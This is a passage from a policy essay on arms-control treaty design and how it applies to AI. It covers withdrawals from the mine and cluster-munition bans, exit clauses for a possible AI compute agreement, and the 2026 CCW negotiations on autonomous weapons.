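| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reports that Lithuania's parliament approved the first exit from that convention by 103 votes to one. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter when every country keeps to them, and that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. The ICRC said that no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before. At least 47 countries condemned the decision but couldn't prevent it. Within 12 months,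 five states that border Russia or its ally Belarus had also left the mine ban, citing the security situation in their region.

According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. Production would begin more than two years after Finland gave notice of withdrawal, which gives its neighbours and the other members time to react.

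The treaties are losing members, and officials preparing the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reported in June that states were also joining more slowly. But states are still joining both treaties. Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions ban in September 2025, which brought it to 112 parties, and Lebanon joined the mine ban during a conflict.

Neither treaty lets a withdrawal take effect in wartime, so Ukraine, a member of the mine ban, could not lawfully leave after Russia invaded. In July 2025 it announced that it was instead suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. It has used and produced mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones, and the campaigners call both the suspension and the mines unlawful.

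The wartime rule is meant to hold a state to its promise when it is most tempted to break it. It also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it still can. The five states that left may have wanted mines anyway, but Ukraine's position showed them that if they waited, they might be unable to leave. An AI treaty with the same rule could lose members during a crisis that never became a war.

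North Korea used the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to give notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving at once, on the grounds that only one day of the old notice remained. Many members don't accept this withdrawal, but the dispute over North Korea's legal status has not led it to disarm, and it tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty and could do so only by giving those weapons up.

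### An AI treaty that members can tailor

The first binding international treaty on AI already leaves a lot for its members to decide. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted this convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed when it opened for signature that September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. By mid-2025 it had none, and China, Russia and India had not signed.

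The convention requires each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention doesn't ban any AI practice itself, so two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same face recognition system without either breaking the treaty.

The convention doesn't cover national defence. Members also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they are expected to respect international law and democratic institutions in those activities.

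The convention's treatment of companies varies by country. Every member must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a member may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and can change the declaration later. The convention allows almost no reservations, but this choice has much the same effect as one. A member can leave on about three months' notice.

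That is a serious weakness if the aim is to restrict dangerous capabilities. In *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, James Baker (2024) notes that companies build nearly all of the most powerful models, so a binding treaty would need a legal way to make them comply. The convention's defenders can fairly reply that its subject is human rights, and that the options kept the United States in the talks. The European Union already regulates companies through its AI Act, whatever other parties to the convention do. But a ban on AI that helps people make nerve agents would not work if each government could decide whether it applied to private developers.

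### How much notice before leaving an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states might leave an agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, while some weaker states that could still develop advanced AI stay out. He reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none includes a condition for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single member may withdraw.

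Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free to resume training before the outsider overtakes them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training at about the time the outsider was ready to start. Among 86 international agreements that other researchers had studied, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

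Finke also wants the agreement to have a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. He acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers could spend the last months preparing to train larger models if they expect the agreement to lapse.

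Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He points to disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Under clauses like these, a state largely decides for itself which events count as extraordinary, so it could cite an outsider's new data centre as grounds for leaving whether or not the data centre was a real threat.

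One exit may also cause others. The three Baltic states left the mine ban together, Finland gave notice 13 days later, and Poland followed within two months of the first three. The mine ban still has 162 members without these five, but an agreement on advanced AI would probably collapse if either the United States or China left, since each would have joined mainly to restrain the other.

Finke's four-month notice period makes sense for a limit on computation because a state outside the agreement has to build something first. A ban on a capability offers no such delay, since a state that had kept a forbidden model, or had a permitted one that its engineers could retrain in a few days, could be ready on the day its notice expired. The notice period would instead have to match the time defenders need, which is much longer for developing vaccines than for repairing software.

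Negotiators could add duties that still apply to a state after it leaves. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have discussed requiring a state that leaves to return the nuclear equipment it received as a member. An AI agreement could require a departing state to return chips or delete shared models, but nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy.

### One outsider and a file that anyone can copy

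A ban on mines helps its members even if other states stay out. When a member clears its fields, its farmers are safer whether or not Myanmar joins, and a mine in Myanmar can't be copied into those fields over the internet. If 35 states outside the ban lay similar numbers of mines and 30 of them join, about six-sevenths of that mine-laying stops.

If a capability fits in a file, one release can reach every country. Suppose that each state outside the ban has a 5% chance a year of allowing somebody to publish a model that helps people start an epidemic. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release from *n* such states over *t* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿᵗ. With 35 states outside the ban, it is 83% in the first year. If 30 of them join, the chance in one year falls to 23%, but over ten years it is still 92%. With only one state outside, the chance over ten years is 40%.

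The example is too simple in at least two ways. Most states can't yet build such a model, so only a small fraction of those outside the treaty matter here. And a government that develops a dangerous model for its army has good reason to keep it secret. It would then be more like a nuclear power than a publisher, although someone could still steal the model and publish it.

Nuclear weapons are a milder example of copying. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so one country outside the treaty helped three others towards a bomb. But the buyers still needed uranium, factories and years of work, and Libya gave up before it had a weapon, whereas someone who downloads a hacking model already has the finished product.

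Members of an AI treaty could apply a kind of pressure that the opponents of mines could not, because a few countries control the production of advanced chips. Baker suggests that members could withhold these chips from states that stay out or break the rules. They could also share the benefits of AI with states that join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with nuclear power. Both methods work best before a dangerous model exists, because an outsider that has already published one can't take it back in return for chips.

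A ban on a copyable capability therefore depends more on including the few states able to develop it than on having many members. Baker thinks a small group could agree much faster than the whole world, but that other countries would suffer from its mistakes without having had a say, and might refuse to join later. He proposes that the group commit to a global agreement from the start, and cites a 1990 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to work towards a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. That ban opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997.

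## Autonomous weapons: the attempt to ban a function of AI

States have tried to negotiate a ban on something AI does in only one case, that of *autonomous weapon systems*, which select and attack targets by themselves. Governments already face Baker's choice here, between a small group that can agree quickly and a slow worldwide process. Members of the CCW, the convention behind the protocol on blinding lasers, have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 the members agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

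Campaigners want to restrict a function that is only a setting on some weapons. The same drone can wait for a pilot to approve each strike or attack by itself, depending on its software. As Anews points out, an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI. A gun that fires at any fast object on its radar can follow simple rules. AI lets a weapon recognise more complicated targets, such as one type of truck or a person holding a rifle, but it can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

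### Two tiers

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban systems that no army could use lawfully or keep under human control. The second would let armies use other autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. A complete ban would be simpler, and simple bans have tended to hold up better in war. But it would outlaw the automatic guns that navies have relied on for decades to shoot down missiles.

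The main dispute is over what belongs in the first tier. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that humans can't meaningfully control. The ICRC's position is similar. States that oppose a treaty would mostly rely on the existing law of war, which already forbids weapons that can't be aimed at a military target. If the first tier only repeated that law, a treaty might make the rules clearer but would ban nothing new.

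### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days over three years to work on "a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date of adoption is 4 September.

The December 2025 draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition covered systems even when an operator had set the target's parameters. It also covered systems that an army used only to destroy objects, so the word "lethal" excluded very little.

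According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the group adopted the final definition that he read it as depending on what a system can do, not on its primary function or intended purpose. The group had considered wording based on function or purpose and not adopted it. A capability test is the opposite of the design test for blinding lasers. A manufacturer can't avoid the definition by calling a weapon defensive, or by selling it as an aid to a human gunner, if the weapon can do the whole job alone. The definition can be this broad because a weapon that meets it isn't automatically illegal.

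The definition seems to contain one exception, for attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they only name a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon.

The December draft prohibited the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects in an attack users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that can't comply with the law of war. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, it made an exception, allowing states to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

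On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the text.

More cuts followed before the text was adopted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The last four were the properties engineers could have tested before an army deployed a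 weapon. The remaining text mostly covers use, so a state could build and store a weapon even if it could never lawfully activate it.

Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers only the law of war, while earlier versions covered all international law. This could matter for policing. Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that police might also use weapons built to hunt people, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

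**Human control.** The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said armies should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system can make alone. They should also be able to deactivate the system in time and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without a person's involvement. The final report still requires control and human judgement, but Italy's delegate described these as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

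Türkiye stated before the adoption that it did not understand control to mean constant, direct control at every phase. In its view, a weapon may act alone, including to protect itself, within limits that a person approved earlier. No delegation replied. Control could therefore mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person marks an area on a map and activates the weapon an hour before the first strike.

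The report doesn't exempt defensive weapons as a class, although the December draft left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. Earlier drafts would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking military objects. The ICRC wanted to restore a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships, because these hardly ever become civilian. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target only for that journey, but an autonomous weapon might strike it in the afternoon, when it is full of commuters.

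### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

A warship's last defence against missiles is often an automatic gun. Its radar detects an incoming object, and its computer opens fire if it classifies the object as a threat. The crew can approve each engagement, but they may switch the gun to automatic mode because a missile can arrive within seconds.

This gun is an autonomous weapon under the September definition because it can do everything alone. It is still easy to use lawfully, since the crew decides when to switch it on, it protects only a small area around the ship, and the missiles it targets are military objects by nature. The ICRC's proposed additions would also leave it legal.

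The crew must still know what else is nearby. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metal strips that confuse missiles. An automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun was a simple machine that followed its rules, but its users hadn't planned for this situation.

For the second case, suppose an army sends a drone over four square kilometres of woodland to attack anyone it finds carrying a rifle in the next hour. This is also an autonomous weapon, since the army has specified only a category of target. But the experts' text doesn't ban it outright. An accuser would have to show that the army couldn't anticipate and limit the drone's effects, or that the drone couldn't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The army could answer that no civilians lived in the wood, that the mission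 was short and that an operator could have called the drone back.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the drone would have to recognise this from a few camera images. The ICRC therefore proposed banning the development and use of any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. Under that rule, nobody would need to argue about the wood. The rule would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even though the weapon would also kill their crews.

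If a scout instead sees a particular squad and the army sends the drone after it, people have chosen the group, so the attack may fall under the exception in the definition. On In den Bosch's reading, a drone that could choose its own targets should count under the definition however the army uses it. A government could use the exception to argue that it doesn't, and an investigator may not be able to tell from the wreckage which order the drone had received.

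### Why some states want a treaty and others don't

The United States welcomed the September report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that its delegate wanted a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review a modified system. He also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

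Russia was more direct, telling the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians.

Israel also opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. In earlier rounds of the talks, it argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

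The argument about precision is a serious one, because a machine doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. It is a reason to allow precise weapons, as the second tier would, but not to let states use weapons whose effects they can't predict.

India agrees with Russia that the talks should stay in the CCW but gives different reasons. It doesn't want rules that hold back civilian research or stigmatise new technology, and it says states face different threats. It asked for more time to deliberate and a forum where states could discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home.

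China says it supports a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In 2018 it said it would support prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its position paper that year, and a working paper it submitted in 2022, give such weapons five features:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
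- They kill or maim whatever the conditions and whoever the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, it covers weapons that hardly any army would want. It would not cover the ship's gun, which has an off switch, or the drone in the wood if its operator can recall it. China could therefore support this ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. At the September meeting, it said only that it wanted the conference to agree on a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

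Treaty supporters say that states have discussed the issue long enough. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Support for negotiations has grown quickly. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states called for negotiations based on the experts' draft in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

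Ukraine depends on drones in a war for its survival, yet it was among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua, citing The Guardian. However, its suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty shows that such a commitment may not hold under pressure.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the latest was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on a binding instrument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to finish the negotiations within a year.

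The seven states had majority support, but under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to stop them. Stop Killer Robots says more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, and Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks.

Early on Saturday 21 November the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will "elaborate" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, together with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

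Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Liu (2025) had predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that negotiations might not begin until after that date.

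"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Campaigners complained that the conference had excluded them and other observers from many discussions. Disputes over procedure prevented members from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing protocols.

The new mandate's focus on applying existing law suits the states that opposed a treaty. An instrument on that subject can usefully explain the law in detail, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further than existing law. Supporters of a ban would have to introduce it as one of the "other possible measures", and every party would have to accept it.

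The consensus rule also affects a text before anyone uses a veto. A state that is content with no agreement can wait until the last night and then demand concessions, because the others have more to lose. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the September text at the last minute. But the United States and Russia did accept the remaining text. They are now on record as agreeing to a definition based on capability, and to the principle that armies need human judgement and control to comply with the law.

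### A treaty outside the consensus forum

Opinion among governments looks quite different when they can vote. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee's resolution a year earlier received 156 votes. The text that the full Assembly adopted in December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), only asked the experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Voting for a resolution is much easier than accepting a treaty, so fewer states would join a treaty than voted for these resolutions.

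Supporters have several ways around the consensus rule. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties (65) call a conference, open to all states, to negotiate a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, and by September there were 70. Panama suggested exploring this route, which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had also raised in a joint paper. But opponents would probably insist on consensus at that conference too.

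The General Assembly could also call a conference that decides by vote. It did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Or willing governments could negotiate on their own, as some did on landmines and cluster munitions.

The case against leaving the CCW is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks, and South Korea said that competing efforts would weaken the work. Stigma might restrain countries outside the treaty, as it did for a time with mines, but probably less effectively. A mine can be recognized on sight, but when a drone kills someone, public evidence often doesn't show whether a person chose the target, so the government responsible could say that one did.

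The case for leaving is that waiting may achieve nothing. Russia says it sees no reason for new restrictions, not that it needs more time to accept them. If it keeps to that position, the experts can't produce a binding ban on hunting people by 2028, however well they draft it. An outside treaty could contain that ban, and it would at least bind its members' armies and arms companies. Waiting also makes a ban harder to agree on, because governments find it harder to give up weapons that their armies have already bought and trained with.

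States could negotiate by consensus first and vote later, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty's text in March of that year. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could work in the expert group until 2028 and then put the result to a vote.

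The weakness of this plan is that they would be voting on a text already weakened to win over the states that blocked it. They would need to draft the stronger provisions separately, starting with the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, and have them ready by 2028. A treaty without the major powers currently looks like the only realistic way to get that ban.

### What the major powers have accepted beyond these talks

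The United States and China have agreed on one limit to what AI may do. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is short and clear and has no exceptions, but it provides no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't restrict AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and such AI could strongly influence a president with a few minutes to decide. Neither government was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

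Later agreements between the United States and China provide for talks. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The reporting channel could help prevent a crisis after an accident, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

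On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They did not promise to rule out any capability. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.
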